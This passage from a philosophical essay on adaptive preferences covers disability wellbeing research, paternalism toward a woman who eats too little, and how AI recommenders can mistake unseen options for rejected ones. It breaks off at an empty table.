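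One problem with the account is that a farmer's daughter who loves farming and never had any other option also falls short of full autonomy, although farming does her no harm. A theorist could avoid this by calling a preference adaptive only if it is harmful and the person had no real alternatives. Khader's complaint about social theories of autonomy also applies, since the account implies that Esther is less autonomous than Ruth simply because she had fewer chances. Terlazzo would reply that this is a criticism of Esther's options, not of her idea of a good life.

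On Khader's definition, an adaptive preference is always bad for the person. Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same preference can be bad for a person from one point in time and good for her from another, because some experiences transform what she cares about. Marriage or a career might do this to Esther. The numbers below are invented ratings, out of 10, of how good each life would be for her.

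| | Life as a shopkeeper's wife | Life as a nurse |
|---|---|---|
| At 18, with either life ahead of her | 6 | 9 |
| At 40, after twenty-two years of marriage | 6 | 3 |

At 18, Esther would be better off becoming a nurse and growing into the work. By 40, she has grown into the marriage instead, and leaving it to train would make her worse off. Terlazzo argues that this can happen on all the most widely defended accounts of wellbeing. Esther's case gives the charity a good reason to keep the school open for her daughter and to stop trying to change Esther. It also raises a difficulty for Khader's definition, because at 40 better conditions would probably no longer change Esther's mind. Her preference would then no longer count as adaptive under that definition, although she still lost the better life at 18.

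### Whether adaptation explains anything

Dale Dorsey thinks philosophers should stop concentrating on adaptation. *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring* (2018) takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive.

Two comparisons help show why someone might think this. The injured runner and Esther both gave up something they could no longer have, but only Esther's case is troubling, so adaptation is not enough to make a preference bad. The second comparison is with Clara, an imagined woman who had every chance of a career but read in a novel that wives should not earn money, and believed it. If this belief is bad for Esther, it is just as bad for Clara, who never adapted to anything. The problem must therefore be something the two women share, such as the content of the belief or its effect on their lives.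 If Esther has a further complaint, it is that her town offered her no work, and she would have that complaint whatever she wanted.

In her definition, Khader largely concedes that a preference is bad because it conflicts with basic flourishing. She doesn't even claim that deprivation caused the preference.

*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* opposes Dorsey's view by placing the fault in the change of preference itself, as when a driver stops caring about fuel efficiency because the efficient car is no longer for sale. Dorsey could answer that the fault is irrationality, and that people can be irrational in the same way without any constraint, for example if they come to prefer a car because a film star drives it. The argument also doesn't help with a girl who never considered a career, since she has not changed her mind.

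If Dorsey is right, adaptation can't make a preference bad, but it can still make a preference less informative, which matters because step 2 is a claim about evidence. Suppose that if girls could choose freely between early marriage and a career, marriage would be better for 40 of every 100. In a town with plenty of jobs, 90% of those 40 want to marry early, and so do 20% of the other 60, for a total of 36 + 12 = 48 girls. If a girl there says she wants to marry early, the chance that marriage is better for her is 36 in 48, or 75%. In Esther's town, where hardly anyone thinks about careers, 95% of both groups want to marry early, for a total of 38 + 57 = 95 girls. If a girl there says the same thing, the chance is 38 in 95, or 40%, the same as before she spoke.

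Nothing is wrong with what the 38 girls want. Adaptation has only made it impossible to tell them apart from the other 57 by asking. Other influences, such as advertising or a wish to please the interviewer, could do the same, so adaptation isn't special even in this respect. But an outsider can easily observe a shortage of jobs, and it is a reason to think the girls' answers may be poor evidence of what they would choose if they had more options. One way to learn more is to create some jobs and ask again.

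The concept of adaptive preferences is often unnecessary. A council deciding whether to build a clinic in Esther's town can count how many jobs and nurses the town lacks without a theory of what the girls there want. The concept becomes useful if the clinic opens and advertises for trainees, but none of the girls apply.

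## Disabled people's reports of a good life

The charity in Esther's town could create some jobs and ask the girls again, but nobody can give sight to a woman born blind and then ask whether she still thinks her life is going well. Researchers can instead ask non-disabled people to predict how disabled people feel, and compare the predictions with what disabled people report. This is a good test of step 3 of the four-step argument, that an outsider has better evidence, because the outsiders have to give a definite answer.

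### Outsiders' guesses

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox* and found that 54.3% of those with moderate to serious disabilities called their quality of life good or excellent. The paradox is that most outside observers would think these people's daily lives undesirable. But nearly half of the group did not rate their quality of life as good or excellent, and because the study interviewed only disabled people, it can't show how they compare with anyone else.

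Medical training does not seem to prevent people from misjudging life with a disability. *Facts About Disability and 'Quality of Life'* (Gill, 1999) reports that 86% of people paralysed by a high spinal injury rated their quality of life as average or better, while only 17% of emergency doctors, nurses and technicians expected such a life to be that good. The advocacy group Not Dead Yet compiled these figures to argue against assisted suicide, and emergency staff mostly see patients at their worst, but a gap of 69 percentage points is still very large.

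Disability scholars often cite such studies as proof that disabled people are as happy as everyone else. Avram Hiller reviewed the research in 2023 and disagreed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026). In most studies, disabled people rate their wellbeing somewhat lower than other people do, and people with certain disabilities rate it much lower. Hiller doubts that discrimination explains the whole difference, but he also found strong evidence that most disabled people lead good lives. On average, then, outsiders are right that there is a difference, but they greatly overestimate it.

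### A week on dialysis

Disabled people might exaggerate how well they are doing, perhaps because they are tired of pity or don't want to seem like complainers. In *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) tried to avoid this problem by asking people about their moods as they happened. They studied 49 people with kidney failure, who spent about three hours, three times a week, on a machine that filtered their blood, and matched each with a healthy person of the same sex and race and of similar age and education. For a week, everyone carried a handheld computer that beeped at random times and asked them to rate their current mood from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). Each person answered about forty times. They also estimated what their average mood would be in other circumstances.

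| | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Average mood during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Their recollection of that week | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Their estimate for life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Patients' estimate if they had never been ill | 1.16 | |

The difference in average mood between dialysis patients and healthy people was small enough to be due to chance, though the study could have missed a real difference of less than about 0.2 points. Healthy people underestimated what their mood would be on dialysis by more than a point, expecting to feel bad on average when the patients actually felt good. The patients also remembered their week accurately, so there is little sign that they were exaggerating.

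Only about a third of the eligible patients agreed to take part, but those who declined described their typical mood much as the participants did. Riis and colleagues could not rule out that patients had come to use the scale differently, so that they meant a less pleasant mood by "very pleasant" than healthy people did. They doubted this, because in other research the gap between patients and healthy people persisted on scales with clearly defined points.

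The patients guessed that their average mood would have been 1.16 if they had never been ill, well above the 0.83 that healthy people reported, so they seem to have underestimated their own adaptation too. Their guess also suggests that they would rather be healthy, which makes them more like the Sunita who minds less than the one who wants less. Anyone who said these patients had adaptive preferences would be wrong about what they prefer, and could have found out by asking them.

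### Contentment without hope

A colostomy redirects the bowel to an opening in the abdomen, where waste collects in a bag. Surgeons can later reverse some colostomies but not others, and which kind a patient gets depends mostly on anatomy. In *Happily Hopeless* (2009), Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues used this difference to compare people with much the same disability but different prospects of recovery. They surveyed 41 patients with reversible colostomies or similar operations and 30 with permanent ones, at one week, one month and six months after discharge.

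| | Satisfaction with life (1–7), one week | Six months | Quality of life (0–10), one week | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 4.06 | 4.52 | 5.57 | 6.89 |
| Reversible | 4.44 | 3.95 | 5.80 | 5.29 |

Patients who knew that their colostomy was permanent became more satisfied, while those with a reversible one did not. Almost anyone would choose a reversible colostomy over a permanent one, so an official who judged by satisfaction at six months would wrongly rank the permanent one higher. This fits the experiments by Laurin and colleagues, in which people accepted a restriction only when it was certain.

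Only 33 patients in the study provided usable scores both at the start and at six months. The researchers also left out the scores of patients whose colostomies had already been reversed, so those who remained in the reversible group were still waiting for the operation. Some of them may have been unhappy because it had been delayed.

People do not always adapt as much as they expect to. *After Adversity Strikes* (Peeters, Smith and colleagues, 2012) describes two studies in which people with new disabilities expected their wellbeing to improve significantly but reported little improvement.

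"Adaptation" also covers several processes, and only some of them give a reason to doubt what a person says. Suppose a climber loses the use of her legs. She learns to drive with hand controls, takes up wheelchair basketball, and eventually stops being upset by strangers who stare. Learning to drive restores something she had lost, which is a gain on any theory of wellbeing. Her new sport makes her better off on a desire-fulfilment theory, because she now wants something she can have. Getting used to the staring makes her better off on a hedonistic theory, because she feels less distress. An objective list theorist might see little benefit in the last two changes beyond the pleasure and achievement they bring. But part of her satisfaction comes from being able to drive again, so it would be a mistake to treat it as an illusion.

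### Barnes's objection

Some disabled people go further than the dialysis patients and say that they value being disabled. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes thinks that critics are usually wrong to dismiss them as having adapted. Her argument, which she directs mainly at Nussbaum's account of adaptive preferences, runs roughly as follows:

1. On Nussbaum's account, a preference is adaptive only if it is for something worse than the alternative.
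2. So anyone who calls a preference for being disabled adaptive must already have reason to think that disability is bad for the person.
3. Whether disability is bad for people is the question in dispute, and disabled people's reports are evidence about it.
4. So a critic needs independent evidence that disability is bad before using the word "adaptive" to dismiss those reports.

Khader's definition places the same limit on the charity in Esther's town. A critic could avoid this limit by returning to Elster's account, which does not require the preference to be bad for the person. But a woman born blind is not much like Elster's fox, because she has never given up a wish to see.

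The best-known part of Barnes's case compares disability with other minority traits. In *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, Barnes (2009) distinguishes a person's quality of life in one area from her quality of life overall. Being gay can make some areas of life harder, because of prejudice and because it limits the usual ways of having children. But few people now conclude that gay people are worse off overall, since many gay people enjoy being gay and find that it improves other parts of their lives. Barnes thinks the same can be true of disability. The writer Rebecca Atkinson, who was slowly losing her sight, was inclined to refuse a cure if one became available, because she found her other senses had grown and other things had started to matter more.

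In *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her 2016 book, Barnes claims only that physical disability does not by itself make a life worse. It may still do so in combination with other things, and it may often or always cause some harm.

Barnes adds that people could equally have used "you have only adapted" to dismiss a gay man's report of a good life. Marsh (2019), in *What’s Wrong with “You Say You’re Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, replies that a sceptic can consistently say that disability is bad for people and being gay is not, and so use the argument only against disabled people. Barnes also argues that majorities should distrust their certainty that disabled people have worse lives by nature, because they have often been wrongly certain of the same thing about women, gay people and racial minorities. Marsh points out that this reasoning would apply to a hermit who says he doesn't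 want human company and is none the worse for it, yet many people would still doubt him.

The comparison shows that an outsider's strong impression is not the independent evidence that step 4 requires, though Marsh is right that it does not show that disability is harmless. A record of constant pain or the lower average ratings in Hiller's review would be better evidence. But those ratings come from disabled people's own answers, so a critic who relies on them can't also say that such answers are worthless.

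### Blind women and contented wives

If a blind woman's word is good evidence that blindness is not bad for her, the Deferential Wife's word seems equally good evidence that deference is not bad for her. Barnes distinguishes the cases by what each woman is content with. She distrusts preferences that result from social wrongs, but not preferences about what a person is like in herself.

| | Content with what she is | Content with how others treat her |
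|---|---|---|
| A woman | "I like being a woman" | "I don't mind that men decide everything" |
| A blind person | "I like being blind" | "I don't mind that nobody will hire me" |

On this reading, the usual comparison between a blind woman who likes being blind and a wife who accepts subordination is a mismatch, because the wife's counterpart is a blind woman who accepts unemployment. Disability activists seldom accept that kind of treatment. Many say they value their bodies but also complain loudly about buildings they can't enter and employers who turn them away. By one of Elster's tests, wanting so much that they can't have is a sign that they have not adapted their preferences. The Deferential Wife shows no such sign, because she seldom wants anything for herself.

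This answer is stronger as a claim about justice than as a claim about evidence. People can get used to a misfortune that is nobody's fault, as the dialysis patients did. If adaptation makes people's contentment uninformative about how well their lives are going, it should do so whether an employer or kidney disease caused the misfortune.

In *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015), Jessica Begon keeps the concept by separating preferences that are a poor guide to a person's own interests from preferences that are a poor guide to what people are owed as a matter of justice. In Aesop's fable, the fox's preference against the grapes he can't reach is a poor guide only to his interests, because nobody owes him grapes. A widow in Bengal who went hungry so that her children could eat may have judged her own interests well, but her choice does not show that widows are entitled to less food.

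Begon says that a preference is a poor guide to justice if the person formed it without a central capability, such as the chance to earn a living. If a woman never had that chance, her indifference to it doesn't show that it is unimportant, but her view counts if she had the chance and rejected it. This avoids much of Jaggar's objection to Nussbaum, because for their views to count, people must have had the opportunities on the list but don't have to value them.

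On this test, most disabled people's views about their own conditions count in full. Begon argues that deafness, blindness and dwarfism do not in themselves remove any central capability, though prejudice and badly designed buildings often do. Nussbaum's early lists of central capabilities included the use of all five senses, which implied that no deaf or blind person could flourish. Since about 2000, she has asked only that people be able to use their senses. Begon thinks chronic pain and severe paralysis are different because they take away central capabilities whatever society does. She would not use preferences formed under such conditions to decide what belongs on the list, but she does not regard the people who hold them as irrational.

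Begon accepts the uncomfortable consequence that if society stopped excluding deaf people, they would have no claim of justice to a cure for deafness, even if some of them badly wanted one. Whether a disabled person lacks a capability also depends on how broadly the list describes it. A deaf woman can use her senses but cannot hear, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers lack a principled way to choose between broad and narrow descriptions. Someone who loses the use of her legs and arms at thirty is another hard case, because she formed her present view without mobility but had mobility for thirty years.

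In *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, Begon wants to keep the concept of adaptive preferences. She warns that if everyone took contentment at face value, mistreatment could continue because nobody complained. She adds that people's satisfaction may be a poor guide to their interests even when their statements about what they would choose in other circumstances are a good one. The dialysis patients' moods, for example, gave no hint that they would rather be well.

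Marsh suggests another way to treat the two women consistently, by asking exactly what each is claiming. A deaf woman is well placed to know that she values being deaf. It is harder for her to know that she would have been no better off if she had been born hearing, because she has never heard anything. The claim that deaf people in general are no worse off goes even further beyond her experience. Similarly, an outsider should believe the Deferential Wife when she says that she is proud of her work at home, but can reasonably doubt that she knows how she would have liked a career. An outsider who has never been deaf or deferential also lacks experience of one side of the comparison.

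Marsh recommends trusting disabled people more, partly because the sceptic's argument also applies to non-disabled people, who adapt too and are mostly optimistic about their lives. If adaptation discredits a blind woman's report that her life is good, it also casts doubt on the same report from her doctor.

### People who have lived in both conditions

Reports from people who have lived both with and without a disability do not settle the matter, because they conflict. Atkinson could see for years and was still inclined to refuse a cure. Marsh cites research by Richard Lucas in which long-term disability often permanently lowered people's wellbeing, even after they had time to adapt. He also cites a survey of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, in which 58% did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. Refusing resuscitation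 is not quite the same as reporting a bad life, but it suggests that something is wrong.

*Misremembering colostomies?* (Smith, Sherriff and colleagues, 2006) provides the most direct comparison. It surveyed 95 people with a colostomy and 100 whose colostomy had been temporary. Everyone in both groups had lived with a colostomy and without one. The former patients rated life with a colostomy lower than the current patients did.

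The former patients may have remembered the colostomy as worse than it was, or the current patients may have adapted and no longer noticed what they were missing. The 2009 study suggests a third explanation. People with reversible colostomies did not become more satisfied while they waited, so the former patients may have accurately remembered a bad few months, while many current patients accurately described a life they had got used to. If so, the two groups were judging different experiences, and neither group's reports show that the other's are mistaken.

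Evidence from people who have changed their circumstances is therefore weaker than it looks in Nussbaum's cases too. Women who learned to read and don't want to go back are judging illiteracy as people who can now read. Their testimony is still some evidence, because almost all of them seem to agree, whereas people who have lived both with and without a disability do not.

### Valuing health for medical priorities

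Health services that cannot pay for everything often compare treatments by multiplying the value of each state of health by the number of years it lasts. The values run from 0, for death, to 1, for full health, and can depend on who supplies them. In a 1978 study that Riis and colleagues describe, dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56, while healthy people rated life on dialysis at 0.39.

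Suppose a health service can afford only one of three programmes. The first keeps a patient alive on dialysis for ten years. The second provides a transplant that restores full health to a patient who would otherwise spend those ten years on dialysis. The third gives a patient with a different illness five extra years of full health.

| | Using patients' value (0.56) | Using healthy people's value (0.39) |
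|---|---|---|
| Ten years on dialysis instead of death | 10 × 0.56 = 5.6 | 10 × 0.39 = 3.9 |
| Ten healthy years instead of ten on dialysis | 10 × 0.44 = 4.4 | 10 × 0.61 = 6.1 |
| Five extra healthy years | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If the service uses the patients' value, it should pay for dialysis and rank the transplant last, but using healthy people's value reverses that order. An official who dismisses the patients' answers as adaptation and uses the public's instead will therefore give less priority to keeping the patients alive, based on guesses that Riis and colleagues found far too pessimistic.

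Using the patients' answers also has a drawback, because the better they say their lives are, the less a cure seems worth. But the patients in the 2005 study clearly thought they would be happier without kidney disease. Their good moods are a reason to keep them alive, but don't justify denying them a transplant.

A health service could try to respect both points by counting a year of life on dialysis as a full year when it decides whom to save, and by judging cures by the opportunities they restore, such as nine free hours a week and an ordinary diet. Some philosophers mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think policymakers should generally focus on opportunities rather than overall wellbeing. The same year on dialysis would then have a lower value when the service assesses a cure than when it decides whom to save. Using two values is untidy, but on a single scale patients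 lose out whatever they say, because reporting a good life weakens their claim to a cure and reporting a bad one weakens their claim to be kept alive.

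## What an outsider may do about an adaptive preference

How much an adapted preference should count depends on what the outsider intends to do, as it does for a health service choosing between saving lives and buying cures. Under step 4 of the four-step argument, outsiders may act on their better evidence, which could mean anything from correcting a statistic to using force.

Suppose steps 1 to 3 are true of Meena. In her village, wives eat last and get the least food. Her house has enough food for everyone, but her husband and sons eat more than they need, while she is anaemic and often dizzy. She says she prefers it this way. She would go on eating little even if nobody minded her eating more, so she isn't avoiding a quarrel. She learned the habit as a girl, when her parents fed her brothers first. She would be better off if she ate more, and a visiting aid worker knows it.

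### Six responses

| Response | In Meena's case | What the outsider needs to show |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the preference less weight in public statistics | A survey counts her as undernourished although she says she is satisfied | Her satisfaction is a poor measure of whether she eats enough |
| Widening options | A canteen offers women a free midday meal | The meal is worth having and worth its cost |
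| Offering information | A nurse tests her blood and explains anaemia | The information is also true and useful to her |
| Questioning the preference | The aid worker asks why a wife should eat less than her sons | She may well be mistaken, and she can safely end the conversation |
| Refusing to assist | He declines her request to deliver her ration to her husband | He does not owe her this help, and refusing won't leave her worse off |
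| Overriding | He makes her eat the ration in front of him while she protests | The benefit is large and likely, nothing milder would work, and it outweighs her authority over her own life |

The survey does nothing to Meena herself, but a mistake would distort a figure, and governments act on such figures. Some theorists measure people's freedom partly by how much they prefer the options they have. Costella (2023), in *Adaptive preferences, self-expression and preference-based freedom rankings*, warns that such measures can count adaptation as a gain in freedom. For example, Meena might seem freer once she stopped wanting the meals she couldn't have.

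The canteen adds a choice without removing any. In *Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint*, Sládeček (2021) argues that a council may build running paths even if nobody yet wants to jog. The nurse's explanation imposes a little more on Meena, since it may worry her and she can't forget it at will. Questioning her is more personal, because it suggests that she may be wrong about how to be a good wife.

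An outsider who refuses to help still affects what happens, and Ben-Moshe's definition of paternalism can include omissions as well as actions. But it is doubtful that the aid worker's refusal interferes with Meena's liberty, because she can still carry the ration home and give it away. If she were too weak to carry it, his refusal would come close to overriding her choice.

Mistakes also do more harm further down the table. Suppose that hearing about anaemia would do Meena 4 units of good if the diagnosis is right and 1 unit of harm if it is wrong. The nurse should then speak up if she is more than 20% sure of the diagnosis. Suppose that forcing Meena to eat would do 6 units of good if the diagnosis is right but 18 units of harm if it is wrong, perhaps because she was placating a violent husband after all. The aid worker would then need to be more than 75% sure, even before counting Meena's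 right to decide for herself.

The order is only a rough guide, because an aid worker who questioned Meena every week for a year might do more harm than one who refused once to carry a bag.

### Mill's case for her authority

John Stuart Mill held that nobody may restrict an adult's liberty just for her own good. In the essay *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin finds two kinds of argument for this in Mill. The utilitarian one is that people usually care most about their own lives and know most about their own circumstances, so outsiders who interfere usually get it wrong. Dworkin points out that this supports only a presumption against interference, not an absolute ban. Anyone who diagnoses an adaptive preference in Meena already assumes that she is wrong about food, but she still knows better than the aid worker what her husband would do if he found out.

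Mill's other argument is that choosing has value in itself, whether or not people choose well, so it protects Meena even when she is mistaken. Dworkin thinks it still allows some paternalism. Mill would not enforce a contract in which someone sold himself into slavery, because the seller would be giving up all his later choices. A similar argument might justify feeding Meena if she were too starved to think clearly, but not if she were only tired and dizzy.

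Mill knew that oppression shapes what women want. He condemned Mormon polygamy, but he opposed using force against it because the women entered it voluntarily. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) calls this a rare failure on Mill's part, because Mill seems to treat the women's consent as settling the matter without asking what produced it. Enoch also considers a kinder reading, on which Mill meant that marrying a man with other wives could be a woman's best option in an unjust society.

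### The endorsement constraint

Some liberals think that overriding people for their own good defeats its own purpose. The philosopher Will Kymlicka holds that a person's life goes better only if she leads it by her own beliefs about what is valuable. Ronald Dworkin likewise denies that something a person considers worthless can improve her life. This view is called the endorsement constraint.

Thomas Hurka, whose criticism Sládeček discusses, distinguishes two versions of the claim that a good's value to a person depends on her endorsing it. On the strong version, a good is worth nothing to someone who rejects it. On the weak version, endorsement only adds to its value. Suppose that Meena endorses going hungry, which is worth 2 to her. On the weak version, eating properly is worth 9 to her if she endorses it and 5 if she doesn't, so a forced meal still improves her life, from 2 to 5. On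 the strong version, the forced meal is worth 0 and makes her life worse. Hurka argues that only the strong version rules out state interference, and that this version is absurd. Kafka, for example, was dissatisfied with work that turned out to be extraordinary. But a book can be excellent without improving the life of an author who despises it.

Whether something can benefit a person who doesn't endorse it seems to depend on the good. Iron will cure Meena's anaemia whether or not she approves of it, whereas a friendship or a religious life is worth little to someone who doesn't care about it. So the endorsement constraint is a strong objection to pushing people into careers or out of marriages, but a weak one to feeding them.

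Meena's endorsement raises a further problem, because her parents taught her to approve of eating less as well as to do it. If her actual attitude is what counts, then the more thoroughly they trained her, the less anyone can do for her. Food could have improved her life if they had left her with some longing for a full meal, but the strong version implies that it can't, because they removed that longing.

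A defender could reply that only autonomous attitudes count, so Meena's rejection of the food would not count against it. But the strong version requires her approval, and ignoring her rejection doesn't supply that. Forcing her to eat would therefore still do her no good until she came to value eating. The reply does support giving her a chance to form a view of her own, for instance by eating at the canteen with women who think differently.

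Richard Arneson argues that some coercion satisfies the constraint. Meena may think that health is valuable but not pursue it for herself, in which case forcing her to eat gives her something she already values. Sládeček answers that a man who admires achievement but spends his evenings drinking beer on the sofa has not agreed to let anyone force him to get up.

Sládeček does allow governments to promote goods that people don't want for themselves, since people can approve of a policy without using what it provides. Many adults never go to the theatre but are glad that schools teach Shakespeare. Meena might support a canteen for the village's girls even if she never eats there.

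### Enoch on consent and injustice

Enoch, whose main example is a woman much like Meena, thinks that consent matters because it helps people to be the authors of their own lives. He separates two values that both go by the name of autonomy:

- **Non-alienation** is living by one's own deep commitments.
- **Sovereignty** is having the last word on matters that concern oneself.

A husband who hides his wife's cigarettes because she longs to quit may help her live more in line with her commitments, but he takes the final decision away from her.

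Enoch thinks Meena's consent is weakened by how her preference arose, rather than by its content. If an injustice against a person shaped her preference in the appropriate way, the preference is less than fully autonomous, even if she endorses it wholeheartedly. A woman who went hungry out of love, in a place where nobody expected it of wives, might be fully autonomous. And if someone used unjust means to replace a person's bad preference with a good one, the new preference would still be suspect. The fox's dislike of the grapes passes this test, because nobody wronged him. It would fail if the grapes had belonged to the fox and Aesop had taken them away.

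The words "in the appropriate way" are there to deal with cases like that of a man who is kidnapped and locked in a room with a piano, and comes to love playing. The kidnapping helped cause that love, but Enoch doesn't think it makes the love any less the man's own. Autonomy also comes in degrees. It falls further when the injustice is more serious and when the injustice played a larger part in forming the preference.

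Enoch can therefore discount Meena's consent without calling her preference bad. He needs a theory of justice to do this, but he thinks obvious injustices will settle many cases. When injustice has shaped a choice, respect for non-alienation gives others little or no reason to leave it alone, but that is not in itself a reason to interfere. Meena's sovereignty is still at stake, and interventions often fail or cost too much. Enoch also exempts a woman who is only choosing the best of several bad options, and says that taking that option away adds insult to injury. She consented to one option over the others, which doesn't excuse whoever left her with such poor options.

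The argument best supports refusing to assist. People have some reason to help a friend with a project they think unwise, because it is the friend's life. Enoch thinks this reason is weaker, and perhaps absent, when the friend has the project because of an injustice done to them. The aid worker therefore needs much less justification to decline to deliver the ration than to make Meena eat it.

Pettigrew (2024), in *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?*, offers a counterexample. A gay man in a violently homophobic society prefers to solve his problems alone. He can't end the persecution by himself, so he grudgingly joins a group of activists. Over time, working with them becomes part of what gives his life meaning, and he would now choose it even if he could succeed alone. Oppression caused this preference, but the preference seems entirely his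 own. Enoch could reply that the oppression didn't shape the preference in the appropriate way, but he admits he can't fully explain what the appropriate way is.

Pettigrew also suspects that Enoch's account is circular. In an imagined society, women can only get jobs caring for others and men can only get jobs that reward self-interest, and each group comes to want the jobs it gets. Whether the society is unjust depends partly on whether these preferences deserve respect, but on Enoch's account, whether they deserve respect depends on whether the society is unjust. This is a serious problem for mild cases. It matters less for Meena, since parents who underfeed a daughter wrong her whatever she later comes to want.

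In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), an essay for the Blog of the APA, Pettigrew proposes looking at how unjust pressure changes a preference. If Meena's parents punished her for asking for food, she may have stopped wanting it to protect herself. If everyone told her that women need less food, she had no other ideas to consider. Either would have left her little room to make up her own mind, so her consent is weaker.

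Pettigrew contrasts these mechanisms with the case of Holt, who never wanted children but has one under heavy pressure from a partner and society. By paying close attention to the child, Holt comes to see games that once seemed dull as a way to bond. The pressure was unjust, but Pettigrew thinks that if Holt now agrees to a second child, the consent is fully effective. The proposal is also useful in practice, because a woman who has heard only one view of what women need may benefit from the nurse's explanation, while one who fears punishment first needs to be safe.

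### "She will thank us"

An aid worker who forces Meena to eat may predict that she will be grateful one day. Parents often act on such predictions, and Gerald Dworkin compares their restrictions to a wager that the child will come to see the point of them. But some interventions themselves cause the gratitude, so a person's later gratitude may not show that the intervention was justified.

Suppose a charity takes Meena to a residential camp for a year. The staff praise her when she eats and ridicule her when she mentions her duty to her sons. She goes home eating well, and thanks them. But she would also have thanked them if they had used the same methods to make her eat even less, so her thanks show only that the methods work.

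Suppose the staff initially think there is a 50% chance that the change is good for her. If 90% of women in the camp would approve of a good change and 90% would also approve of a bad one, her approval leaves the chance at 50%. If 80% would approve of a good change but only 20% of a bad one, her approval raises it to 80%. Her later approval is therefore evidence only to the extent that she would have withheld it if the change had been bad for her.

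Nobody should run the bad camp to find out, but the staff can make her approval more informative. They can stop the praise and ridicule, tell her exactly what they did, and leave her free to eat little again. A year later, someone with no connection to the charity can ask her in private what she thinks. The charity should also find the women who left early, and decide in advance how much regret would make it close the camp. Enoch suggests a similar standard. To make an adapted preference her own, a person may need to understand how injustice shaped it and then endorse it with that understanding, from motives that injustice did not also produce.

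Ronald Dworkin accepts that later endorsement can sometimes justify paternalism, but not if the methods left the person less able to weigh the merits of the change. Wolfe (1994), in *Liberalism and Paternalism*, objects that this limit is arbitrary. It does not seem arbitrary, because it excludes the camp, where people would have come to approve of whatever the staff taught. Literacy classes meet the condition more easily, since a woman who can read has more ways to find errors in what her teachers told her.

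Even genuine approval afterward does not show that the intervention was permissible. Holt may truly love being a parent, but that did not give Holt's partner the right to apply the pressure. Approval also comes too late to guide the aid worker, who has to decide when he can only guess what Meena will think.

The aid worker might appeal instead to what Meena would agree to now if she understood her situation. Enoch argues in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* that such hypothetical consent can sometimes matter. In Enoch's view, it can show that a decision fits a person's deep commitments, but it does not give her the final say. If Meena cares deeply about living to raise her sons, the aid worker can tell her that eating more would help, and see whether she agrees. But if he has to imagine what she would choose had she grown up in another family, he is no longer consulting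 her commitments.

### State, doctor, aid worker and friend

Hurka imagines a philosopher who knows he should be reading but can't resist the television, so his wife makes him read. Sládeček thinks the philosopher could accept this from her, but not from police officers who came to switch off the set. People allow those close to them liberties that they do not allow officials, even though officials sometimes know better. Sládeček points out that a government may know that a man needs a vaccine when his wife has learned from an obscure internet forum to fear it.

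| | Knowledge of Meena | Power over her | Whom it answers to | Can she leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Figures about thousands of women like her | Laws, fines and benefits | Courts and voters, often slowly | Hardly ever |
| Doctor | Her blood count, and a few minutes' conversation | Treatment and professional authority | Professional bodies and courts | Yes, if there is another clinic |
| Aid worker | Several visits, perhaps through an interpreter | Food, loans and jobs | Mainly an employer and its donors | Yes, but she may lose the ration |
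| Friend | Years of shared history | Affection and approval | Meena herself | Yes, at the cost of the friendship |

The state is well placed to correct its statistics and open canteens, which depend on knowing about women in general, but not to override Meena's preference. A law on who eats first, like the ban on veiling that Narayan opposes, would treat women alike even though their reasons differ, and none of them could easily escape it. Enoch suggests that there may be good reason for the law to protect choices in general, including some that are not autonomous, because officials can seldom tell which ones are autonomous and might have to pry into women's lives to find out.

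A doctor has the strongest grounds for offering Meena information, because she can measure things that Meena can't feel. If Meena understands the diagnosis and refuses treatment, the doctor should normally accept her refusal.

The aid worker is in the most awkward position because he controls things that Meena needs and she has little means of holding him to account. When he asks why she eats so little, she may think next month's food depends on her answer. Khader's deliberative procedure depends on such conversations, so the charity should give someone else control of the rations and make sure Meena knows it.

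A friend can question Meena more freely than an official or an AI adviser can, and can refuse to help her skip meals. Unlike them, a friend may remember whether Meena ever complained about her brothers' larger portions. But a friend who grew up in the same village probably learned to eat last too, and may see nothing to question.

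## How AI systems learn and reshape adapted preferences

Many AI systems learn from people's choices and assume that those choices reveal preferences. If those people adapted in the same way as Meena, the system can miss that her preference is adapted, for the same reason a friend from her village can.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version of this assumption, called Boltzmann rationality. It says that the probability of a person choosing option c is proportional to

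exp(β × U(c))

where U(c) is the utility she expects from the option and β measures how reliably she picks the best one. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she picks the best option almost every time. Suppose a job-seeker picks care work twice as often as shop work when she can see both. If β is 1, the model puts care work about 0.7 higher on its utility scale (the natural logarithm of 2). But if she never sees any management jobs, her choices contain no information about how much she would like one.

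### A job-seeker who never saw the better jobs

Tess left school at sixteen and looks for work on a website. For a year, a filter hid well-paid jobs from anyone without a degree, although many of the employers didn't ask for one. The site carried 500 well-paid adverts that would have suited Tess, but she never clicked on any of them because the filter hid them.

The site then replaces the filter with a recommender that learns from the year's records. If it treats every advert Tess didn't click on as one she didn't want, it will count all 500 as rejections. An observer who infers from Farida's veil that she likes it makes the same mistake. A more careful programmer would count only the adverts Tess was shown, which gives 0 clicks out of 0 and is no evidence either way. But the recommender still needs a starting estimate, and if that comes from the records of similar users, the filter will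 have affected those too.

Suppose a site displays 100 adverts each week. A new user would get 20 well-paid ones, but Tess gets only 2 in the first week. After that, the site divides the space between well-paid and other adverts in proportion to her clicks on each in the previous week. She always clicks on 20% of the other adverts.

| Well-paid adverts on display | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
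|---|---|---|---|---|
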